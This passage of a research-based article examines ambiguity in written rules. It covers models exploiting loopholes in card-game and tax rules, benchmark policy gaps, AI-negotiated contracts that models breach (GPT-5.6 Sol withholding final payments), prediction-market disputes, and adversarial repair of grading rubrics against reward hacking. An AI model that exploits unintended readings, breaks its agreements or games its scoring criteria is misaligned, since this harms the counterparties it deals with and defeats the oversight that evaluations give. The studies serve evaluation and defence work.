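Another set of scenarios used tax laws and card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", like the fee clause above. The researchers ran each rule twice, reversing the payoffs the second time, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would score 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the card game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest among the commercial models, but far below 100. In one published example, it first concluded that it had earned 10 points, then looked for another valid interpretation and claimed 90. When the rules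 were unambiguous, it followed them 93% of the time, so it was not simply ignoring them.

The tax results are harder to interpret because many models believed that the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay less. A model with this belief may see no conflict between saving tax and following the law's purpose. The third set used 36 short stories, such as one in which a worker must put "some paper" in a printer. The models that exploited the word "some" also tended to choose loopholes in these stories. Whether the request came from a boss or a subordinate made no consistent difference.

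The experiment shows that a model can identify what someone means and still use another reading. It doesn't show that models look for loopholes on their own, because their prompts included instructions to keep the objects, minimize the tax or maximize the points. Greater reasoning ability doesn't always lead to more exploitation, since models trained to reproduce the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 generally did not use the loopholes. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Their written reasoning also may not reveal what produced their answers.

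### When an unstated reading sets the score

Newer models face similar problems in tests of customer-service agents. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined a benchmark in which agents follow the written policies of an airline and a shop. For each task, an annotator had chosen one correct outcome. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on wording that had more than one reasonable reading.

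One clause lets agents offer compensation "after confirming the facts" and changing or cancelling the reservation. Agents usually read this as requiring the customer to change or cancel first, so they refused to compensate customers who hadn't. The annotator had read it more generously, so the agents passed only one of 24 attempts at the two tasks that depended on the clause.

| Model | Tasks with a policy loophole | Other airline tasks |
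|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

The model that did best on the other tasks did worst on these, the opposite of what one would expect if these tasks were simply harder. Cao found that GPT-5 was the most likely to explore workarounds, and the annotator's reading often ruled them out or required something else. Some of the gap may come from selection, because a task counted as affected only if at least one attempt had failed. The size of each model's gap is also uncertain, because there were only seven tasks and four attempts per model.

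The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven tasks but did not change the policy. Two of the tasks depend on whether a customer with a basic ticket may upgrade it and then change the flight. The revised version allows this in one task and forbids it in the other, though one sentence in the policy would have settled both.

The shop's policy also had unclear wording, but this affected no scores. For example, the policy doesn't settle whether a customer can cancel a modified order, but the software blocks any further changes to one. Limiting what an agent can do may therefore work where better wording is hard to find. The airline's rules were more complex and its software checked less, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

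### Contracts that models draft and negotiate

Models also leave gaps in contracts they negotiate themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts as customer or supplier. Prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied in some versions. The models agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of their contracts had a contingency clause, such as one that reduces the next payment after a short delivery. About 15% of the deals left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. In one of the most uncertain versions, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average.

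The models included contingency clauses when the researchers prompted them to, but the contracts were hardly more complete or easier to fulfil. A contingency clause helps only if it covers what goes wrong. Other calculations showed that well-chosen clauses could have improved the deals, so the models seem to have chosen theirs poorly.

Clear terms did not ensure that the models kept their contracts either. In a separate test, the models carried out contracts written by the researchers, with a partner that kept its promises as long as they did. Depending on the model and its role, they broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, and as a customer it typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not help. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same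 partner again, lowered the rates to between 3% and 13%. The original prompts told the models only to maximize their own gain, so the high rates show what happens when models are given no reason to comply.

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models write 8,956 contract clauses and a panel of models grade them for legal risk. The panel rated 24% of the clauses ready to use, 36% ambiguous or otherwise risky, and 23% seriously flawed. One typical weakness was a promise of "commercially reasonable safeguards" for customer data with no measurable standard. The percentages probably overstate the problem in everyday drafting, because the prompts targeted 34 known kinds of failure and each clause's overall grade was its worst grade on any of nine dimensions.

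Serious problems were most common in clauses for consumer contracts, at 27%, compared with 19% for government contracts. The main fault was shifting too much risk to the consumer, through broad disclaimers or by letting the company change the terms on its own. Companies usually supply consumer contracts, so this fits the idea that drafts favour the side that asks for them. But the models may just be copying the one-sided contracts in their training data.

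The client's identity also seems to matter. For *Artificial Incompetence* (2026), a law student asked ChatGPT to advise fictitious clients on a standard commercial lease. ChatGPT recommended renegotiation less often, and suggested smaller changes, when the client was an individual rather than a company or nonprofit. An individual could therefore get a weaker draft even from a model that is supposed to be working for them. Neither study directly tested whether drafts favour the instructing side, which would require giving a model the same deal and changing only which side it worked for.

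### Reading doubtful terms against the drafter

Under the old rule of *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward", a court that still has doubts about a term after ordinary interpretation prefers the reading that goes against the party that supplied it. Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* applies this rule to standard forms and to other contracts that one side drafted. In the bonus example, the vendor supplied "substantial". If ordinary interpretation left it unclear whether 12% qualifies, the vendor would lose the bonus, so it would have been better off defining the word.

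The rule that doubtful contract terms are interpreted against the drafter has several limits. Leib and Thel (2016) show that it isn't settled whether courts should use it to guide interpretation from the start, as a tiebreaker or only as a last resort. It is strongest in US insurance law, where every state follows it. Companies can often avoid it with a clause declaring that both sides drafted the contract, and Delaware's Court of Chancery has enforced such clauses. The rule also does little about gaps in a contract, because a gap contains no doubtful term to interpret.

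Ambiguity can even help the drafter. Horton's *Flipping the Script* describes US states moving away from a strict version of the rule for standard forms. Some courts refused to let customers sue as a group because the company's own contract was ambiguous, so each customer would need separate evidence of what it meant. Boardman's *Contra Proferentem* (2006) examines why ambiguous standard wording survives even though courts read it against the drafter. An insurer, for instance, may prefer an old clause that courts have interpreted to a clearer one that they haven't.

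Janzen, in *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts*, asks what happens to rules like this when an AI tool writes the text. The Trans-Lex wording suggests that the rule depends on who supplied the term, not who composed it. If the vendor's agent writes "substantial" and the vendor sends the draft to the client, the vendor supplied the word. That remains true if the client uses the same model to review the draft, although the vendor could argue that the client had an equal chance to spot the problem.

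The rule stops working if both sides ask the same model for a neutral draft, since neither side supplied the wording and the model's developer is not a party to the contract. It is also hard to apply if two agents rewrite each other's clauses many times and nobody keeps the earlier versions. The parties can avoid this by saving the drafts and prompts, or by agreeing in advance on who will interpret doubtful terms.

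When both sides use the same model, they are more likely to overlook the same problem. Even different models make some of the same mistakes. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models identified the missing clause in 119 commercial contracts 87% of the time, but all six got the same five contracts wrong. If two copies of one model miss a vague term, interpreting it against the drafter penalizes whichever side happened to send the draft.

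Developers could apply the same rule to the sprint contracts between coding agents by telling the evaluator to interpret any ambiguous criterion against the generator that proposed it. The generator would then gain nothing from vague wording. But the evaluator has to notice the ambiguity first, and a copy of the generator's model may miss it by reading the criterion the same way.

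## What prediction-market disputes show about written criteria

Traders in prediction markets often keep betting while a result is in dispute, so the public prices reflect how they expect vague wording to be interpreted. On Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges, public blockchain records also let reporters compare how people bet with how they voted on disputed results.

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. As Steptoe explains, traders bet against each other, not against the exchange. One Yes and one No together always pay $1, so if Yes costs 60 cents, No costs about 40. Someone who buys Yes at 60 cents gains 40 cents or loses 60, and breaks even on average if the event has a 60% chance, so people read the price as a probability.

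### Who decides which side gets paid

Polymarket leaves disputed results to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) outlines the process, and Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, explains the voting:

1. Someone proposes a result and posts a bond as security.
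2. Others have between two hours and two days to challenge it. If nobody does, the result stands.
3. After a first challenge, the process starts again with a new proposal.
4. A second challenge leads to a vote, which takes 48 to 96 hours. Each token carries one vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

Voters earn money by siding with the majority, so they have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose. This works well when the answer is obvious, but otherwise voters may follow a large holder or a statement from Polymarket.

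Polymarket can also add clarifications to a market's rules after trading has begun. These cannot change a question's "fundamental intent," according to company documentation cited by Cross (2026) in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The company's newer US platform doesn't use UMA votes, but most Polymarket trading takes place on the international platform.

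Kalshi settles its own markets under its rulebook, and one of its rules gives it discretion over ambiguities that the others don't cover. A spokesperson told Devor that Kalshi avoids disputes with carefully worded contracts that "contain provisions for all possible event scenarios".

### What a price means once the facts are in

Suppose the judge might read a rule broadly or narrowly, and r is the chance of the broad reading. A fair price for Yes, in dollars, is then

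price = r × P(broad) + (1 − r) × P(narrow)

where P(broad) and P(narrow) are the chances that events will satisfy each reading. If something then happens that satisfies only the broad reading, P(broad) becomes 1, P(narrow) becomes 0, and the price is r. From that point on, a price of 60 cents means that traders see a 60% chance of the judge choosing the broad reading. They are no longer betting on the event.

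One Kalshi market asked whether the announcer of a football game would say the word "turf". Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) recounts that the price of Yes rose sharply from 25 cents when the announcer said that a player "turfs him". Everyone could hear the word, so the remaining question was whether "turfs" counts as "turf".

Betting on an interpretation can attract more money than betting on the event. In 2025, Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The market's first result was Yes, but the final result was No. Trading totalled $242 million. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that about $138 million of it came in the last six days, after the market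 should have settled.

### Did Cardi B perform?

In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, where she danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Traders had bet more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform and more than $10 million on Polymarket's (Cohen, 2026, *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*). "Perform" could mean taking part in the show live on stage or, for a musician, only singing or playing an instrument.

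Polymarket's first result was Yes. Someone disputed it, but the final result was also Yes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

Kalshi's rulebook already excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", but the company could not settle whether Cardi B had sung. It used its discretion to pay each side its last price before trading was paused, 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes.

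Cohen reports that Kalshi returned all the money to its users. That is true of traders as a group, since the 26 cents paid on each Yes contract and the 74 cents paid on each No contract add up to the full dollar, but it is not true of each trader. Someone who had bought Yes at 10 cents made 16 cents, while someone who had bought it at 60 cents lost 34. If the last price already reflected the halftime show, Kalshi in effect paid traders according to their own guesses about how it would rule. One Yes holder complained to the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and asked for about $3,700.

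The two exchanges had different rules and different judges, so this case can't show how much of the difference came from the judging. It does show that a definition can settle one question without settling the next.

### Was the Iran deal permanent?

Polymarket had a market on whether Iran and the United States would reach a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026. The agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them (The Block, *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, 2026). Temporary agreements did not qualify (Chepkova, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, 2026).

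Just before the deadline, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. Yes buyers pointed to President Trump's statement that the deal was "now complete", to Iran's confirmation, and to public statements describing a permanent end to military operations. No buyers pointed to a 60-day ceasefire and to the unresolved questions of Iran's nuclear program and sanctions. The memorandum referred to a later "final deal", according to a market description on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trading. Two days after the deadline, Trump said that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

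The rule defined "permanent" with words almost as vague, such as "lasting". The "or" in the definition caused more trouble, because an agreement that declared hostilities over would satisfy the first half without promising anything about the future, even though the question asked for a permanent deal.

Shortly before the announcement, Yes on the 15 June contract cost 16 cents and trading in the contract totaled $36.1 million, according to Struct. A few days later, Yes cost $1 and the total was $144 million. About three-quarters of the trading therefore came around or after the announcement, although some of those traders were reacting to the news rather than the wording. Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that trading on all the Iran peace-deal contracts had passed $345 million by 15 June.

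The final result was Yes, which more than 99% of voting power had backed while the vote was still open. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026), a report in Russian, puts the total at nearly $480 million and says some losing traders plan to go to court. They also object that the formal signing took place on 17 June, after the deadline. Polymarket soon had a new market on whether the parties would "physically" sign the deal by 30 June. That wording settles the question about signing but doesn't cover permanence.

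### Did Strategy sell in time?

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds large amounts of bitcoin. Polymarket ran a market on whether the company would sell any by 31 May 2026. The market would resolve to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on that date. The main sources for deciding this were information from the company and on-chain data (the public record of bitcoin transactions), with credible news reports as a secondary source.

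On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket's market on a Strategy bitcoin sale was still open, and the price of Yes rose to 81 cents. Polymarket then added a note to the rules: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell almost to zero. Two successive proposals to resolve the market as No were challenged. On 3 June, 98.6% of voting power supported No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

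The No side had a practical argument, because a market has to close on the available evidence at some point and nothing had publicly confirmed the sale by the deadline. But the original rule set a deadline for the sale, not for disclosure. A trader who reported losing $500,000 pointed out that if only confirmation by 31 May counted, the market should have closed that night. The trader also argued that voters had to follow the rules as Polymarket published them, including the new note. If so, the lopsided vote is poor evidence that the original wording favoured No.

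Coinlive describes a June "resolution clarification" that overturned an apparent result and wiped out about $3.8 million in positions across 1,838 accounts. It doesn't name the market and lists the Strategy dispute separately, but the two are probably the same case. Coinlive mentions a 20-year-old student who lost a $35,000 bet. MEXC's *Polymarket rejected bets tied to Strategy’s Bitcoin sale* (2026) also describes a 20-year-old student who bet on the Strategy market, and The Block mentions a trader in that market with a stake of that size.

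If the cases are the same, the losses were far smaller than the headlines suggested. Cross reports $175.2 million in trading on the market, and The Defiant (2026) reports about $85 million. Trading volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so it can be many times larger than the amount at stake when the market settles.

### Did Trump speak to Xi?

Two weeks into the war with Iran, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to China's president, Xi Jinping, about the conflict, and he answered, "I have." Polymarket had a $12 million market on whether the two would talk in March. Devor reports that Chinese state media, which often announce such calls, never confirmed one.

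On 29 March, the price of Yes began to climb, eventually reaching 96.5 cents, although there was no fresh news about a call. A UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced support for Yes on Discord, the chat platform where voters debate. Polymarket then said there was no "consensus of credible reporting" of a conversation in March. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the final result was No.

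Both readings are reasonable. Trump would have been on any such call, so he was in a position to know, but his answer gave no date and nobody else confirmed it. The dispute was about what evidence should count. The price moved as expectations about the vote changed, while the evidence stayed the same.

### Four faults in the wording

A single extra sentence could have settled each of these disputes in advance. The sentences in the table are illustrations.

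| Dispute | Main fault | A sentence that would have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardi B, Polymarket | Undefined term | "Appearing on stage without singing or playing does not count." |
| Cardi B, Kalshi | Missing source | "A singer counts only if the official broadcast carries that singer's voice." |
| Iran | Undefined term | "An agreement that leaves a final deal to later talks does not count." |
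| Strategy | Timing gap, then a changed rule | "A sale by the deadline counts if the company discloses it within 30 days." |
| Trump and Xi | Missing source | "A public statement by either leader is enough to confirm a call." |

The opposite sentence would have worked just as well in every row, as long as traders saw it before they bet. A drafter could have foreseen at least the Strategy problem. The company's filing covered sales up to 31 May and came out the next day, so a sale just before the deadline was likely to become public after it. The fix would, however, tie up traders' money for another month.

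Unlike the other faults, a rule change can happen however good the first draft was. Clarifying a rule before anyone knows the facts is like ordinary drafting, but clarifying it afterward can do harm because it decides who gets paid.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions from blockchain records and counted 1,549 official clarifications. Of the clarifications that the study could match to a request for a result, 83% came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer. These weren't necessarily late, because Polymarket's newer systems create the request long before the facts are in, and the median wait for a proposal was between two and nine days. The records don't show when the facts became public, so they can't show how many clarifications resembled the one in the Strategy market.

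The financial research firm Galaxy proposed that exchanges lock the criteria when a market opens. That would have protected the traders who relied on Strategy's original rule, but it would also have stopped Polymarket from repairing a real gap before the facts came out. Banning changes only after the event has occurred would avoid that problem, although someone would have to decide when the event had occurred.

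### How often disputes happen

Most markets settle without a dispute, but the dispute rate depends on what one counts. The figures in the table come from *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), Nechepurenko, and a statement Polymarket gave to Devor.

| What the source counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 558 disputed events | 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025 | 0.40% |
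| 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposed results | 1.0% |
| Markets that reached a UMA vote | All Polymarket markets over 12 months, as of May 2026 | 0.21% |

The second rate is higher partly because one question can go through several proposals and disputes. The third is lower because only a second challenge leads to a vote.

The best-known figure on Polymarket disputes is a count rather than a share of all markets. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had triggered disputes by mid-May 2026. The count comes from Betmoar, a trading terminal, and already exceeded the total for 2025, according to *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026). But the number of markets was also growing quickly. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (ACDC, 2026) found that Polymarket opened almost 15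 times as many sports markets in 2025 as in 2024, and was on course to open about seven times as many again in 2026. The share of markets that are disputed could therefore be falling even as the number of disputes rises.

Disputed contracts account for a larger share of the money traded than of the number of markets. Outlook Money reports that 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in combined trading went to a vote in April 2026. Polymarket handled $26.2 billion in the first quarter, according to ReadOn, or about $8.7 billion a month. The comparison is rough because trading in a contract can build up over several months, but it suggests that contracts that reach a vote account for far more than 0.21% of the money. Large markets may cover more contentious subjects, and they also give losing traders more reason to look for another reading.

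A dispute rate doesn't measure how often rules are badly drafted, because some challenges have no merit and a vague rule causes no trouble if events satisfy every reading of it or none. The meaning of "perform", for example, would not have mattered if Cardi B had stayed at home. The figures also cover only Polymarket, so they can't show whether Kalshi's more detailed rules prevent disputes.

### Judges with bets of their own

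UMA holders may vote on markets they have bet on. Devor took a random sample of 50 Polymarket markets that had gone to a vote over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the result, and in every case the vote matched the bet. According to The Defiant, the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts but found a voter with a direct stake in only about one in five disputes. The Journal's figure may be lower partly because it included disputes that never reached a vote.

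A vote that matches a bet doesn't prove that money influenced the vote, because people who think the answer is Yes will naturally bet and vote Yes. ReadOn describes a former committee member at UMA.rocks, a group that pools members' votes, who admitted routinely betting and voting this way. They argued that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, while those with bets work to find the right answer. Voters with bets do have more reason to study the question, but their bets also give them a reason to favor one answer.

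Polymarket told Devor that incorrect voters lose part of their stake, which discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome. This is a good answer for verifiable outcomes, but when the dispute is about wording, the "incorrect" voters are just the ones in the minority. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the conflicted votes had been too small to change the results.

The size of the largest holdings may matter more. Nine wallets cast about half of the votes on Polymarket results over three years, and Cross, citing Bloomberg, reports that they almost always voted together and for the winning side. One losing trader calculated that seven of the 565 voters in the Iran vote held more than half the voting power. At least three wallets in that vote had bet on Yes and voted for it. Large holders might vote together because they coordinate or because they independently reach the same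 answer, and it's impossible to tell which from voting records alone.

UMA's defence against manipulation is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it. In May 2026 all the tokens together were worth about $46 million, so a majority would have cost at least $23 million, and buying that many would have pushed the price up. A majority of the tokens used in a vote would cost less. Whether this is enough protection depends on how much traders stand to win when a market settles, which trading volume doesn't measure.

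Polymarket has refunded traders once, after a vote it called wrong. Plans to improve or replace the voting system are on hold, according to Cross.

Kalshi avoids these conflicts because it has no outside voters. But it both writes and interprets the rules, much like the vendor who took the arbitrator's place in the bonus example. Kalshi has less reason than the vendor to favour one side, since its traders bet against each other, though it still has a reputation and business to protect.

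### What the US regulator requires

The CFTC has mostly left contract wording to the exchanges. After the Cardi B dispute, it stressed that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks. But later in 2026 it sought public input on how prediction markets resolve contracts, and received more than 3,500 comments.

The agency then proposed a rule for contracts on certain subjects, including war and games. In deciding whether such a contract is against the public interest, it would consider "settlement integrity deficits" and other factors, but no single factor would be decisive. As the law firm K&L Gates describes it in its *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), the proposal sets no standard for how an exchange must word a contract. By October the agency had both a rule and a proposal on event contracts, according to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026).

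Stricter federal rules might not have prevented the Iran, Strategy and Trump–Xi disputes. All three went to UMA votes, which Polymarket uses only on its international platform, and Cross describes that platform as outside federal jurisdiction.

### What carries over to models that draft criteria

People probably wrote the rules in all four disputes. According to The Paypers, a Kalshi employee fills in a template and an AI agent checks the wording. Polymarket publishes AI-written news timelines, which an analysis in CJR (2026) found to be full of errors and invented stories, but none of the reporting on these disputes attributes the market rules to a model. The disputes therefore provide no evidence about whether a model would slant a draft in its own favour.

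Traders who stand to lose money will look for another reading of a rule whether a person or a model wrote it, and a model that wrote "permanent" without defining it would have caused the same dispute. The four faults can also appear in other criteria. For example, a rubric that requires "accurate" figures without naming a source leaves the judge in the same position as the voters on the Trump–Xi market.

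Prediction markets reveal only some of the ways written criteria can fail, because most traders can't change the outcome. They have to wait for an event that falls into a gap in the rules and then argue about it. A model in training can produce work that falls into the gap, and do so thousands of times, so criteria that would survive years of trading could still fail quickly in training.

Wen and colleagues tested whether models could flag risky rules before trading starts and found that they were bad at it. They gave four models the text of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and asked which would end in a dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 34% of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged about 20% of the rest. Only about 0.4% of real markets end in a dispute, so at those rates fewer than one in 100 of its warnings would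 be right.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from unclear events and conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the rules doesn't seem decisive. That may go too far, because the rules of an undisputed market can have the same gap as those of a disputed one. The rule for Strategy's 30 June market presumably had the same timing gap, but the sale was public by then, so nobody needed to argue about it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But even a model that read rules perfectly couldn't know which events will happen, so it makes more sense to ask a model what a rule would pay in a specific case, such as a sale disclosed a day after the deadline, than whether the rule will cause a dispute.

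## Testing and repairing draft criteria before use

The most direct way to test draft criteria is to write an answer that meets every one but still fails the task. The valuation workbook that got full marks despite ignoring debt and cash was such an answer. Mutation testing checks software tests in a similar way, by planting faults in a program. To test a rubric, a person can write a bad answer, or a model can generate many.

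### How RubricArmor attacks and repairs a rubric

Yang and colleagues automated this check in a system called RubricArmor. A model drafts a rubric from the user's request, and then several agents try to break and repair it:

1. An attacker writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. A verifier grades the answer on each criterion separately.
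3. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm. This judge sees the request, the answer and the description of the defect, but not the rubric or the scores.
4. If the judge confirms the defect, a repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this failure and similar ones.
5. The verifier grades the same answer under the revised rubric, and a reviewer checks the change.

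An attack succeeds only if the answer meets every criterion in the rubric and the quality judge confirms the answer's defect. The system accepts a revised rubric only if the same answer fails at least one of its criteria and the reviewer approves the revision.

In the Paris example, the attacker answers that the capital of France is Paris, in Asia. The verifier gives this full marks, and the quality judge confirms that the location is wrong and that the mistake matters. The repair agent might then require answers to state that Paris is in Europe. That would catch the bad answer, but it would also fail the correct answer of just "Paris", so the reviewer should reject it. A better criterion would require Europe only if the answer names a continent for Paris. The reviewer is necessary because even a pointless requirement would lower the bad answer's score if that answer happened to miss it.

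The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. It stopped early for more than half of the rubrics. That could mean these rubrics had no serious gaps left, or only that the attacker couldn't find them.

### How much the repairs helped

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and safety. For each pair, a rubric earned one point if the better answer scored higher and half a point if the two tied. The table gives the average accuracy across the nine sets.

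| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rubric drafted in one call | 70.11 |
| Attacker only describes possible defects | 71.69 |
| Attacker writes a passing answer with no deliberate defect | 72.80 |
| ChasingTail, the best competing method | 73.97 |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09 |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little. On one set of difficult chat questions, it lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%, possibly because repairs for unconfirmed defects penalised good answers. The full method gained about 7 points over a single draft, more than the gains from the two partial versions combined. The rubrics barely grew, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on JudgeBench.

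Repairs helped some drafting models more than others, and the difference didn't depend only on the models' strength. On JudgeBench, repairs raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 61.5% to 64.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 85.4% to 86.3% for GLM-5.1. Switching from Gemini to GLM-5.1 raised accuracy on this benchmark more than repairing Gemini's rubrics did. However, JudgeBench answers are objectively right or wrong, so a strong model may solve the problem and put the solution in the rubric, which it can't do for open-ended work.

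The repaired rubrics also worked well in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests and compared rubric methods on five measures per model. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons, although the lead over the next-best method was less than a point in eight of those. The results on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, are more convincing because the training didn't use the physicians' criteria. All three models scored highest there on average after training with RubricArmor's rubrics. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 35.3 before training, 36.0 after training with rubrics drafted in one call, and 37.9 after training with the repaired ones.

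### Blind spots in the loop

In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the first draft and played the attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer. Only the verifier was a different model, GPT-4.1-mini. The quality judge never sees the rubric, so the rubric's wording can't sway it, but it has the same knowledge as the attacker. If the model treats a wrong drug dose as correct, the attacker has no reason to use that dose as a defect. It might even present the correct dose as a mistake, and the judge might agree. The repair agent would then write the wrong dose into the rubric. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can spread this way.

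Repairs also helped in every repeat of the tests, which used four other drafting models and five other verifiers. But whenever the drafting model changed, the models in the other four roles changed too, so the results can't show how many more defects a quality judge from another model family would catch. Using one would still be a sensible precaution, as would asking a person to check the defects that the judge confirms.

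The attacker also looks only for bad answers that pass. The reviewer is supposed to notice when a repair would exclude good answers, but the system doesn't test this. In the experiment with security reports, a model's repeated revisions produced a rubric that failed nearly all the correct reports. Developers can guard against this by keeping a few known good answers in different styles and checking that each new version of the rubric still passes them. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares rival rubrics on artificial pairs of answers and discourages unnecessary criteria, which may also help. But it relies on a model to compare the answers, and that model may misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code.

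Adding a criterion isn't always enough to repair a rubric. A new criterion for debt and cash, with a weight of 1, lowered the faulty workbook's score only to 0.91. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a failure clause, which names a condition that makes a whole group of criteria count as unmet, whatever else the answer contains. In the valuation rubric, the first two criteria are worth 6 of the 10 points. If they formed a group that failed whenever the share value ignored debt or cash, the faulty workbook would score 0.4. More detail on those two criteria couldn't restore the points, although points from other groups would still count. A badly worded failure clause could distort a score more than a badly worded criterion, because it cancels several criteria at once.

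### Criteria that change during training

A rubric that passes every adversarial test can still become useless during training. Many training methods rely on differences in score between several answers to the same request. When every answer gets the same score, the answers provide no training signal, even if some are better than others. Some developers therefore revise the criteria as the performer improves.

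Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the performer and the rubric writer together, using two versions of the same small model. At each step, the performer writes several answers to a medical question and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. A separate model scores every answer under every rubric, and each answer's average score is the performer's reward. The rubric writer's reward gives equal weight to four things:

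- how widely the rubric spreads the scores
- how varied its criteria are
- how closely it resembles an existing reference rubric
- how much answers improve, as measured by the reference rubric, when the performer revises them using the new one.

The table shows results for the 4B model. The first two columns give the average percentage of available points it earned on medical questions, and the last gives the percentage of general instructions it followed completely.

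| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Evolving rubrics with references | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Evolving rubrics without references | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without reference rubrics, the model did well on the benchmark it had trained for but fell below the untrained model on the other two. The references seem to have kept the criteria from becoming too narrow. A version that never updated the rubric writer still beat the fixed reference rubrics, so part of the gain didn't depend on the writer learning. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard was smaller for an 8B model, at 42.3 against 38.3. They warn that training both roles from one base model could amplify shared biases.

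Rubrics can be revised when their scores stop separating answers, rather than at every step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first studies a method that switches between training the performer and the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. By step 1,000, all the answers to a given request got the same score for 44% of requests. The paper's own system, RACE, checks whether answers with similar scores also have similar wording and meaning. If they do, it skips them. If they differ, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to train the rubric writer. RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule and 71.1 for the best method whose rubrics were written in advance.

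RACE penalizes a new rubric that reverses the old one's ranking of the two saved answers. The penalty prevents sudden changes of direction, but it can also preserve mistakes. The old rubric could barely tell the saved answers apart, and a tie-breaking rule ranked them if all the scores were equal, so some of the rankings that the new rubric has to preserve are arbitrary. Even so, RACE's rubrics identified good answers better than the fixed schedule's did on two separate benchmarks.

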